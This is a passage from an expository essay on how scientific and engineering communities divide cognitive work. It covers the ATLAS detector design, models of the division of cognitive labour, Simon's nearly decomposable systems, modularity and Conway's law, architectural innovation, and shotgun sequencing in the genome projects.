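Sometimes fixing one clash caused another. ATLAS had planned a superconducting magnet with 12 coils and an inner bore of 10 metres, but had to reduce it to eight coils and 9.4 metres because of cost and risk. The subsystems inside the magnet lost a tenth of their space, which left no room for the inner detector's electronics. A task force, whose members were told to consider the whole detector rather than represent their own subsystems, made room by opening gaps between the calorimeter and the muon spectrometer. The new cables then ran close to power supplies and picked up noise. Shielding stopped the noise, but particles would interact with the shielding and disturb the calorimeter, so the designers had to minimise those interactions.

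Unlike the other panels, the muon panel listened to the competing proposals without questioning them closely, and in December 1993 it recommended one with hardly any explanation. The losing groups revolted, and the collaboration rejected the recommendation. The panel turned out to have overlooked serious problems with production and installation tolerances, which supporters of the rival designs had known about and tried to solve. By April 1994 the muon groups had agreed on a new design that drew on all three competing technologies.

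Tuertscher and colleagues treated this contrast as a natural experiment. They analysed 2,419 internal notes, using words such as "because" and "therefore" to estimate how much each community justified its choices. They also used the topics each person wrote about to work out who had knowledge in more than one area. In the early design phase, the calorimeter community scored higher than the muon community on both measures. Unexpected technical problems delayed 9% of the calorimeter community's design tasks, by an average of 2.7 months, and 14% of the muon community's, by an average of 6.7 months.

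These figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. They compare only two communities, and the muon spectrometer may simply have been harder to design. People can write "because" before a poor reason, and a co-author of notes on two subjects may understand only one of them. The records of delays also begin in 1997, when the muon community had largely caught up on both measures, so its early habits could explain the later delays only through choices it had already made. Tuertscher and colleagues do not claim that the comparison proves a cause. They base their causal inference on the history.

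### The three claims at CERN

Claim (a), that no one knows the whole, is about as well supported here as it could be. Thousands of people can know that the Higgs boson exists, but nobody knows all the reasons for believing it. Overlaps between specialists' knowledge do not change this, because each overlap covers only a small part of the detector.

Claim (b), that no one directs the whole, needs qualifying. Nobody could order the ATLAS institutes to accept a magnet or a coolant, but ATLAS does give some people the job of looking at the whole. The spokesperson reviews every paper and has final responsibility for its quality, and the task force on the magnet had explicit instructions to consider the entire detector.

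The case offers no direct support for claim (c), that no part is generally intelligent. Narrow components do much of the work. The trigger automatically rejects nearly every collision, other programs assemble the tracks, and neural networks help to pick out the interesting events. But physicists choose the examples on which those networks train, and they measure what the trigger misses. When a coolant in one subsystem threatened another, the people who objected had learned a good deal about a subject outside their own, which a narrow component cannot do.

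Once somebody has found a clash, finding it again may not require a physicist. A program could easily check every new cable route against the positions of the power supplies. The designers of ATLAS used this kind of settled knowledge in late 1994, when they agreed on preliminary interfaces so that the groups could work separately. By the end of 1995, the smaller magnet had forced them to reconsider who got which space.

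## Can a scientific community reason better than its members?

While the ATLAS panels compared detector designs, some groups were working on designs that would be rejected, though nobody knew at the start which ones. Since about 1990, philosophers have built mathematical models of such situations, in a field called formal social epistemology. They represent a scientific community as a set of simple individuals and work out how it should divide its effort, share its results and settle its disagreements.

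Simulated scientists are useful here because they are simple. Every member of ATLAS is generally intelligent, but a simulated scientist may only be able to choose between two drugs and update one number. If a community of such scientists reasons well, claim (c), that no part is generally intelligent, is true of it by construction.

### Ten chemists and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives each chemist better odds, so everyone uses it. But only model-building happens to work for this molecule, so the community fails to find the structure.

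Suppose there are ten chemists. If *n* of them use X-rays, that method succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and if *n* build models, that method succeeds with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first chemist on the X-ray method contributes a 40% chance of success, but the tenth adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. The first to build models would add far more. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the community fails only when both do, so its chance of success is

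1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances for the two methods. (Kitcher keeps his algebra simple by assuming that the methods never both succeed, which these numbers would not allow.) With all ten chemists on X-rays the chance is about 0.80. With six on X-rays and four on models it is about 0.87, the best they can do.

Chemists who each pick the better method will not produce that split, but Kitcher suggests that selfish chemists might. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that if a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win. An X-ray chemist's chance of winning is then *p*₁ divided by the number of people using X-rays, and they compare this with their chance if they switched to models.

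| X-ray / models | Community's chance of success | X-ray chemist's chance of the prize | Same chemist's chance after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.799 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.839 | 0.089 | 0.150 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.858 | 0.100 | 0.117 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.866 | 0.113 | 0.094 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.867 | 0.131 | 0.078 |

Three chemists switch, but a fourth would be worse off switching, so the community settles with seven chemists on one method and three on the other, which is almost as good as the best split. This calculation ignores the competition to be first if both methods work. If a coin toss decides which team was first in that case, only two chemists switch, and the community's chance of success is still 0.858.

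Real science has something like this prize. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and everyone else gets little, however close they were. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains the rule as a way to allocate effort among research programmes for society's benefit.

The device can fail, for example if model-building has no chance of success with fewer than four people and a 40% chance with four or more. A lone chemist who leaves the X-ray group then gives up a 0.08 chance of the prize and gets no chance in return, so nobody leaves. But a laboratory director who takes three students along gives each of the four a chance of 0.10. Kitcher concludes that a little local autocracy can make a community more flexible. The rule may also have harmful effects that the model leaves out. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017)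 argues that it systematically discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that institutions inside and outside science also help to distribute the effort, so incentives need not do it all.

### When hearing less helps

Scientists can also keep pursuing alternatives without wanting a prize, if results spread slowly enough. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, so only C and D try the new one. The new treatment is better, but C and D each get a discouraging result, with probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

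If everyone hears both results, even D's confidence falls:

(0.66 × 0.4²) / (0.66 × 0.4² + 0.34 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.46

All four go back to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one by using it, so they never discover their mistake. This bad luck has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if D had not heard about C's result, D's confidence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and D would have run another trial.

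Zollman then simulated larger groups and varied who heard from whom. In a ring, each researcher hears from two neighbours. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. Groups of ten researchers settled on the better treatment about 97% of the time in a ring and about 89% in a complete network, but took much longer in the ring. Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six researchers and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two.

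The treatments in these simulations are almost equally good. The old one works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and the researchers know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Among 1,000 patients given the new treatment, the expected number of successes is 501 at the higher rate and 499 at the lower, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of success rates and group sizes. When the new treatment's success rate was 51%, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points, and from 52.5% they could detect none. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring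 was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

The effect therefore requires a hard question, a small community and little data. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that we can tell which real communities meet these conditions, and they think there are better remedies for those that do, such as having researchers agree on how much evidence they need before dropping a theory, while still reading everything. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) accepts that diverse opinions matter little when problems are easy. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting what people knew of one another's attempts sometimes helped a group search. But in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches diverse can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

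### Stubborn scientists and sensible groups

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks ask how far results like these generalize. Their thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. They test it in a model where scientists repeatedly choose among a fixed set of actions, such as working on a particular theory, and see the results of their neighbours' choices. A method counts as good if the chance of choosing the best action approaches 1 in the long run.

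A method that is good for one person can be bad for a group. A scientist might usually work on the most successful theory so far but sometimes pick one at random, with probability 1/*n* at stage *n*. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, every theory keeps being tried. But the scientist might experiment less when colleagues supply more of the evidence, so that with one colleague the probability falls to 1/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the scientist will make fewer than two random picks on average. If both scientists do this, they may settle permanently on the wrong theory.

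In the reverse case, the scientists are stubborn: each has a favourite theory, returns to it with probability 1/*n* and otherwise works on whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, such a scientist may never test the best theory enough to recognise it. In a connected group where every theory is somebody's favourite, someone always keeps returning to the best one, and the results gradually convince that scientist's neighbours and then their neighbours. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that the whole group converges on a best theory, although no member would reliably do so alone.

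They support the thesis with a qualification. Under a stricter standard, where each member's method must work however misguided the other members are, a group whose members all succeed will succeed too.

It is also hard to find real groups that reason well even though their members are clearly irrational. In a standard experiment, people each draw a few marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether it holds more red or more blue. If the first three say red, a fourth person who draws two blues and one red should also say red, and so should everyone who draws the same later. A few misleading draws at the start can therefore lead a whole line of rational people to the wrong answer. In practice, some participants ignore the crowd and announce what they drew, which helps the group by giving those behind them fresh evidence. Zollman declines in a review to call this irrational, because these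 participants may be acting altruistically. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about real cases of rational groups with irrational members, and argue that such sequences of announcements can be understood as a form of cooperation.

### Three experts and an inconsistent report

A group that has gathered its evidence may still have to combine its members' opinions on several connected questions. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* gives the example of an expert panel on air pollution. The panel must judge whether average particle pollution exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre (*p*), whether residents have a significantly higher risk of respiratory disease (*q*), and whether it is true that "if *p* then *q*".

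| | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | true | true | true |
| Expert 2 | true | false | false |
| Expert 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

In the discursive dilemma, each expert is consistent, but majority votes accept *p*, accept that *p* implies *q*, and reject *q*. List and Pettit (2002) prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting procedure can always give complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, gives every member equal weight and applies the same rule to every proposition.

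The table nearly proves this for three people. Exactly two experts accept *p*, two accept "if *p* then *q*" and two accept "not *q*". A procedure that counts everyone equally and treats all propositions alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent, and so is rejecting them, because that means accepting "not *p*", "*q*" and the denial of "if *p* then *q*", which implies *p*.

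List and Pettit conclude that a group has to give something up. It can let a chair decide, discuss the matter until opinions converge, or make no judgement where members disagree too much. Often the most attractive option is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion, and this panel would then accept *q* although two of its three members reject it. List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's view on a question cannot generally depend only on its members' views on that question, and has to depend on their views across many questions.

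List describes a version for specialists. Experts on air measurement vote on *p*, experts on human physiology vote on the link, and the group derives *q* from the two results. Nobody needs to understand both subjects, and a very simple program could derive *q*. But as with Bird's physicist and mathematician, *q* follows only if both groups mean the same thing by *p*. It doesn't follow if one group means yearly averages and the other means daily peaks. Somebody also has to choose the premises. The panel in the table must reject the link if its premises are *p* and *q*, but must reject *p* if its premises are the link and *q*.

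### Copies of the best solver

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page proved the best-known result about diverse groups in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their model, problem solvers search a set of possible solutions, each with a value that everyone recognises. A solver starts from one solution and improves it until stuck. In a team, another member then continues from there, and the search ends when nobody can improve the result.

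Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, A, B, C and D, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver X can move from A or B to D but gets stuck at C. Solver Y can move from A to B and from C to D but gets stuck at B. Averaged over the four starting points, X scores 3.75 and Y scores 3. Two copies of X still score 3.75, because both get stuck at C. X and Y working together always reach D, so they score 4.

Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that one solver is better on average than the rest, and that for any solution short of the best, some solver can improve on it. Their theorem compares a large enough random team with an equally large team of the best performers, both drawn from a much bigger pool. The random team will almost certainly include every kind of solver, and so will always find the best solution. The other team will consist entirely of copies of the best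 solver. A random team can do worse if it is too small. If X and Y are equally common, random pairs average about 3.69, slightly worse than two copies of X, but random teams of three average about 3.84.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has almost no content. The published version also needed to assume that no two solutions have the same value, because otherwise solvers could move back and forth forever between equally good answers. Even when corrected, she argued, the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. One assumption guarantees that some solver can always improve on a solution that isn't the best, and the method of choosing the "best" team fills it with copies of the same solver, unlike any real university department.

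Thompson is right that the theorem cannot be used to decide whom to hire. But it does show that a ranking of individuals can be a poor guide to choosing a team, since Y has a weak average but can take the one step that X cannot. How often this happens is an empirical question. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the best solvers differed from one another but tended to get stuck in similar places, and randomly chosen teams did better than teams of the best. The simulations gave solutions random values, so finding a good solution did not help locate a better one. Zollman's review reports that diversity has little benefit on smoother problems, because individuals are likely to succeed alone.

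### Who sets the problem?

These models show that a community can reason well even if its members are simple. Zollman's simulated researchers can only treat patients and apply Bayes's theorem, yet ten of them connected in a ring nearly always find the better treatment.

These groups have little to integrate, though. Kitcher's chemists succeed if any one method works, and Zollman's researchers combine their results by counting successes. Angere and Olsson (2016) distinguish such questions from those that groups divide into parts, for which they consider communication essential. The voting models do combine judgements about different things, but only on the assumption that everyone interprets them the same way.

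Each modeller has also done much of the thinking in advance. Kitcher supplies the molecule, the two methods and the assumption that anyone can recognise a correct answer. Zollman's researchers know the two success rates the new treatment could have. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues keep the set of actions constant throughout, Hong and Page give every solver the same scale of values, and List gives his panel its three propositions. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, note that philosophers have understood the priority rule as a way of distributing work over "pre-existing research programs".

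Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's simulated scientists have more to find out. *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes epistemic landscapes in which each point is a research approach with a certain payoff, and the scientists learn the landscape's shape by exploring it. But the modeller still designs the landscape and decides what counts as a high payoff. In other models in Zollman's review, individuals can change whom they trust or listen to, so the community partly organizes itself. None of the models discussed here lets a community decide that it has been asking the wrong question.

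This may partly be a limit of modelling, since every simulation needs a starting point. A modeller could let the simulated scientists build new methods from simple pieces, and they might find some that nobody had listed. Choosing a new measure of success would be harder, because they would need a reason to prefer it. Magnus (2007) raises a related problem for accounts of science as a whole, including Kitcher's. Magnus argues that we can describe a system as distributed cognition only if we think of it as performing a task, and that the task these accounts assign to science causes problems for them.

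Real collaborations quite often change the question they are trying to answer. In the ATLAS dispute over binary ice, a Zollman network could have reliably compared how well coolants carry heat away, but it could not have added the risk to neighbouring equipment to the comparison.

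## When can a problem be split into parts that are worked on separately?

The preliminary interfaces that let the ATLAS groups work separately lasted only about a year. How long such interfaces can last depends partly on how strongly the parts affect one another, for reasons worked out by Herbert Simon, an economist and theorist of organizations.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperature within each room evens out in a few hours, though the rooms may still differ widely from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

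A building with four cubicles is enough to show the arithmetic. Cubicles 1 and 2 share room A, and cubicles 3 and 4 share room B. Heat flows between two cubicles in proportion to the difference in their temperatures. The strength of this coupling is 1 per hour inside a room and 0.01 per hour between any two cubicles in different rooms. For cubicle 1 this gives

d*T*₁/d*t* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₃ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₄ − *T*₁)

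and the other three equations have the same form. Subtracting the equation for cubicle 2 from this one shows that the difference between them shrinks exponentially, at a rate of 2.02 per hour. The difference between the average temperatures of the two rooms shrinks at only 0.04 per hour, about fifty times more slowly.

Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 26 and 18 degrees, and those in room B at 16 and 12. After two hours the cubicles in room A are within about 0.1 degrees of each other, while the room averages, which started 8 degrees apart, still differ by 7.4. That gap takes about 100 hours to shrink to 0.1 degrees.

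A specialist who studies room A and ignores room B will predict that room A settles at 22 degrees. After two hours room A's true average is 21.7, close to the prediction, but after a day it is 19.5. To forecast a day ahead, the specialist also needs room B's average temperature, but not the two separate temperatures that make it up. Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. In the short run each group behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends only on the aggregate behaviour of the others.

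But weak links can add up. In a building with 51 such rooms and the same couplings, each cubicle has one strong link and a hundred weak ones that together are as strong as the strong one. Differences within a room then fade only about three times as fast as differences between rooms, so a specialist can't ignore the other rooms for long. Simon accepted that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but thought that such systems are common in nature.

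### Two watchmakers

Simon uses a parable to explain why systems built from stable parts are common. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts each, and customers often phone them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable subassembly, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100 + 10 + 1), and a phone call destroys only the one he is working on.

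Let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each step, and *E*ₙ the expected number of steps needed to put *n* pieces together. Going from *n* − 1 pieces to *n* takes one more step, and with probability *p* that step ends in a phone call and a fresh start. So *E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₙ, which gives

*E*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*

If the chance of an interruption at each step is 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly and about 1,170 for a watch. At ten seconds a step and working continuously, Hora takes a little over three hours and Tempus nearly nine months, about 2,000 times as long. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000 because he counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts. Five is the average number of steps lost when the phone rings, but about nine attempts in ten are uninterrupted and take all ten steps.

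Subassemblies also add work. If the phone rings only once in 10,000 steps, Tempus needs about 1,052 steps to finish a watch and Hora about 1,111, because Hora must make 110 extra joins. A team that rarely loses work to interruptions may therefore do better without dividing the problem.

Hora also has an advantage that real designers often lack, because a finished subassembly stays right whatever happens to the rest of the watch. Simon's example of a safe shows how large this advantage can be. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs only about 500, because he can confirm each dial before the others are right. Many engineering problems give no such signal, as the ATLAS engineers who favoured binary ice discovered.

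### Deciding what others need not know

Designers can also make a problem easier to divide. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) describes a method for doing this in software, called information hiding, which the computer scientist David Parnas proposed in the 1970s. Each programmer should work on a module built around a design decision that is hidden from all the other modules, and programmers should share as few assumptions as possible.

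Suppose a payroll program stores employees' birth years as two digits. If twenty modules read those digits directly, changing to four digits means rewriting all twenty. If only one module reads them and the others get employees' ages from it, a programmer can change only that module, and the other programmers never need to learn how the program stores birth years. But they may need to know something the interface leaves out, such as how long the module takes to respond. If each request takes a second and the payroll program makes a million requests, the job takes more than eleven days, even though every result is correct.

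Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark applied the idea to whole industries in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Design rules set the architecture, interfaces and tests in advance, and the makers of each module can then decide everything else. IBM's System/360, which Baldwin and Clark regard as the first modular computer system, let specialized firms enter the industry by making a single kind of module.

As with the dishwasher's data sheet, whoever writes the rules needs knowledge that the people following them can then do without. According to Colfer and Baldwin, designers have to map how the parts depend on one another, and find out why, before they can remove selected dependencies by rule. A narrow component without that knowledge could perhaps follow such a rule very well, but could not have written it.

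Firms that skip the mapping risk dividing the work along the wrong boundaries. Colfer and Baldwin found ten studies in which firms did this and performed badly, a mistake they call premature modularization. Even an explicit interface can fail if its reader lacks the background to interpret it. Chrysler once gave a supplier detailed specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers, but the supplier did not understand some of them and the design failed. The two firms started over, this time with daily phone calls and regular meetings, and the second attempt worked.

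### Do designs copy the organizations that make them?

Somebody also has to decide who works on which part, and *How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968) argues that this decision shapes the design. If two parts of a working system exchange something, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface; otherwise, they had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the system's connections will therefore match a diagram of which groups talked to each other, once any parts designed by the same group are merged into one.

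Conway's law is that organizations design systems whose structure mirrors how their own people communicate. In one of Conway's examples, a research firm assigned eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. Five people worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

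Conway put "proof" in quotation marks when he gave this argument, and conceded in a footnote that it might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. The argument also covers only the connections that designers intend, and nobody at ATLAS intended the new cables to pick up noise from the power supplies.

Conway's more useful point is that people choose how to split a problem when they know least about it. Eight people can form 28 pairs, and ATLAS's 3,000 authors about 4.5 million, so managers have to limit who talks to whom. They do this early, based on a preliminary idea of the design, which Conway thinks is almost never the best one. Each time they delegate a task, they make it harder to pursue any design that would need people to talk across the new boundary. They are also reluctant to reorganize, because abandoning a design is expensive and makes them look uncertain.

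Researchers have since tested for mirroring, a match between the structure of an organization and the technical structure of what it makes. Suppose Bob's task depends on Alice's, and Carol's task depends on neither of theirs. Mirroring then means that Bob and Alice talk, share an office or work for the same firm, while Carol needs no such tie to either. Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies from before mid-2015, 68 of which examined whether technical dependencies and organizational ties coincide.

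| Subject of the studies | Number | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Single firms | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Mirroring is clearly common among firms. Of the 50 studies in the first five rows, 35 found it and only four found none. These are published studies, many about software, cars or semiconductors, so the counts don't give the share of all firms that mirror. They also don't show whether the organization shapes the design, as Conway thought, or managers build departments around a product that already has obvious parts.

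MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, came closer to isolating the organization's effect by comparing matched pairs of products, one from a tightly coupled organization and one from a loosely coupled one. In every pair the loosely coupled organization had made the more modular product, and the potential for a change in one component to spread to others differed by up to a factor of eight. Still, a firm can work against this tendency. When open-source programmers rejected Netscape's Mozilla browser code as too complex, a team inside Netscape made it more modular without changing what it did.

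Ten of the 18 studies of open collaborative projects, most of which write software, found no mirroring. Colfer and Baldwin consider one of the ten flawed, but excluding it still leaves nine of 17. Many of these projects produce modular programs, but they often have no fixed assignment of people to modules. In the FreeBSD project, for example, programmers in different parts of the world changed the same module on the same day.

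Strangers can work on almost any part of a shared program because the program itself contains much of the information they need. A contributor reads the current version, changes it, runs it and checks the result, and anyone can restore an earlier version if the change does damage. Biologists call this stigmergy when insects coordinate through the marks they leave in their surroundings. It works for small changes that do not depend on what anyone else is about to do. For the parts of a program that depend heavily on one another, Colfer and Baldwin describe a small core of contributors who work across the whole system and talk to one another often. So even a program that strangers can change has a few people with overlapping knowledge who look after its most interdependent parts.

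### A machine that looked like a copy

Mirroring saves effort as long as the connections between the parts stay the same. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) examines what happens when those connections change. It distinguishes component knowledge, or how each part works, from architectural knowledge, or how the parts fit together. A maker of ceiling fans knows how blades and motors work, and a portable fan needs both. But in a portable fan the motor sits in the room with the user, and the sizes of the motor and blades and the weight of the housing affect one another in new ways.

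Their main evidence comes from machines called photolithographic aligners, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Light shines through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In the earliest commercial machines the mask touched the wafer, which could damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. Proximity aligners leave a small gap between the two.

In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners and introduced the first one that could also work in proximity mode, with a gap between the mask and the wafer. To do this, Kasper slightly modified the mechanism that already separated the two while an operator lined them up. In a contact machine this mechanism did not have to be very accurate, because the mask and wafer became parallel when they touched. In a proximity machine it had to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly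 parallel to the wafer throughout the exposure. Whether it could do so depended on how it was connected to the rest of the machine.

Customers complained that Kasper's proximity aligner was inaccurate. Kasper's engineers blamed wafer-processing errors, which had caused most of the trouble with contact aligners. When Canon brought out a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of their own. They had judged it by the criteria they used for contact aligners, which gave no weight to Canon's redesigned gap mechanism. Canon made 67% of all sales of proximity aligners up to 1986, while Kasper, which left the industry in 1981, made 8%.

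Henderson and Clark interviewed more than a hundred people and found similar failures of recognition at all four of the industry's changes of architecture. GCA, a later market leader, also called its rival Nikon's machine a copy. Even after GCA recognized the threat, its engineers could not easily match Nikon's performance. The company had organized them by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted.

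The people interviewed already knew who had won, which may have made the mistakes easier to see. Henderson and Clark acknowledge that Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment, large-scale manufacturing and repeated changes of top management. But neither hindsight nor these other problems easily explain why skilled engineers inspected Canon's machine, which had the better design, and missed what was new about it.

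This complicates the critics' argument that general intelligence holds specialist work together. Everyone at Kasper was generally intelligent. They could have understood the gap mechanism if they had thought it worth investigating, but they judged it good enough based on their experience with contact aligners. An automatic inspection using the same criteria would also have passed it. General intelligence makes it possible to see that a division of work has become outdated, but an organization can still direct its members' attention elsewhere.

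### Firms that know more than they make

Some firms protect themselves by learning about the parts they buy from others. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied aircraft engine control systems in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*. Suppliers make many of the components, but the engine makers know much more than their own production requires. Brusoni and colleagues argue that these firms keep the extra knowledge because the technologies in an engine develop at different speeds, so one part can get ahead of the others, and because the parts of a new engine can affect one another in ways nobody predicted. A firm that knew only its own products could not judge how a supplier's new component would affect the rest of the engine.

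Brusoni and colleagues link a looser relationship between engine makers and suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, questions how sharp that change was, because electronic controls had been coming in gradually during the period that Brusoni and colleagues class as hydromechanical. If Mukai is right, the engine makers had more time to learn than the earlier account suggests, but they would still have needed about as much knowledge of the suppliers' components.

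Colfer and Baldwin call this arrangement partial mirroring: firms divide the tasks along technical boundaries but let knowledge overlap them. In 20 of the studies that looked at performance, firms did this, and all of them did well. The record is probably too good, since management researchers tend to choose successful firms, as Colfer and Baldwin point out. Their other results on performance are mixed. Mirrored organizations did well in 21 studies and badly in six, while unmirrored ones did badly in ten and well in 13. (The paper gives a total of 64 for the studies of firms' performance, but its categories add up to 70.)

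Some projects succeeded even though the division of work between organizations did not mirror the technical divisions in what they were building. They include alliances of firms that worked closely together on something new, such as a military aircraft. Tuertscher and colleagues' history of ATLAS, a particle detector, is one of the studies in this group. The partners had to share most details because nobody yet knew which would matter. Colfer and Baldwin argue that a rule or standard can handle a dependency once the people involved understand it, and that until then they have to talk. The genome projects, for example, could divide sequencing among laboratories once they had agreed what counted as a finished stretch of DNA.

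### Noticing that the split has failed

Testing sometimes reveals a bad split before anyone suspects it. In the 1970s carmakers began to use a stronger steel that allowed thinner body panels. Henderson and Clark report that engineers at one company designed a bonnet in the new steel by their usual methods, and in testing it shook with the engine's vibrations. With ordinary steel, those methods had always kept the bonnet and engine compatible, though no one quite knew why. This is encouraging for builders of narrow components, who may not need to understand every interaction between parts. But the engineers had no warning that their methods would fail with the new steel until they tested the bonnet, and they then had to learn about an interaction they had never needed to consider.

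Firms can also receive warnings and fail to use them, as Kasper did with the complaints about its machine. Colfer and Baldwin report that Brusoni and Prencipe later linked the grounding of two aircraft fleets to firms' reliance on working relationships that had suited an earlier design. Even people who see the problem may be unable to act on it. The American construction industry, for example, consists of many specialized firms, each suited to current building practice, and it struggles to adopt improvements that several of them would have to make together.

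Competition can correct a bad split even if the firms responsible never recognise it. In nine of the ten industry histories that Colfer and Baldwin reviewed, the established firms were well organized for the old architecture when a better one appeared, and they then either reorganized or left the industry. Chipmakers could buy from Canon without knowing why Kasper had misjudged the gap. But somebody at Canon first had to work out a better arrangement, and the market then took years to select it. A spacecraft programme with one launch can't wait for competition to correct a bad split, so it has to pay people to watch the interfaces before the flight.

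## How far did standards replace understanding in the genome projects?

A genome should be easier to divide than a spacecraft. It is a long sequence of four chemical letters, or bases, and the human genome has about three billion of them. A group that reads one stretch doesn't change what its neighbours will find in the next, so a genome comes close to Simon's nearly decomposable system. The Human Genome Project, which publicly funded laboratories in six countries carried out between 1990 and 2003, relied on this. More than 2,800 researchers share authorship of the paper on the finished sequence, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004). About as many sign an ATLAS paper, but the genome researchers' results only had to join end to end.

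### Reading one clone

No machine can read a human chromosome from end to end, so researchers read short pieces and join those that overlap. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. The project's researchers first mapped each chromosome by placing landmarks along it, many of them short sequences that occur only once in the genome. Any laboratory could test for these sequences, so two groups could compare maps without exchanging DNA.

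The mappers also cut the DNA into large pieces and grew each piece, called a clone, in bacteria. They used the landmarks to help pick a series of clones that overlapped along the chromosome. Each sequencing centre took a region, broke its clones at random into small fragments and ran these through machines that read about 500 bases at a time. Software assembled the reads. Finishers then closed the gaps and corrected mistakes, and annotators marked the genes.

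Suppose a clone has 150,000 bases and a centre makes 2,400 reads of 500 bases at random positions. The reads add up to 1.2 million bases, or eight times the length of the clone. One read covers any given base with probability 500/150,000, which is 1/300. The chance that all 2,400 miss it is

(299/300)²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00034

so about 50 of the 150,000 bases remain unread. A gap opens where a read ends and no other read covers the next base, which gives 2,400 × e⁻⁸, or 0.8 gaps on average. With half as many reads, the centre would miss about 2,700 bases and have 22 gaps. With 1,200 more reads than it made, it would gain only another 50 bases. A manager can decide when to stop from this arithmetic alone, without knowing what any of the DNA does.

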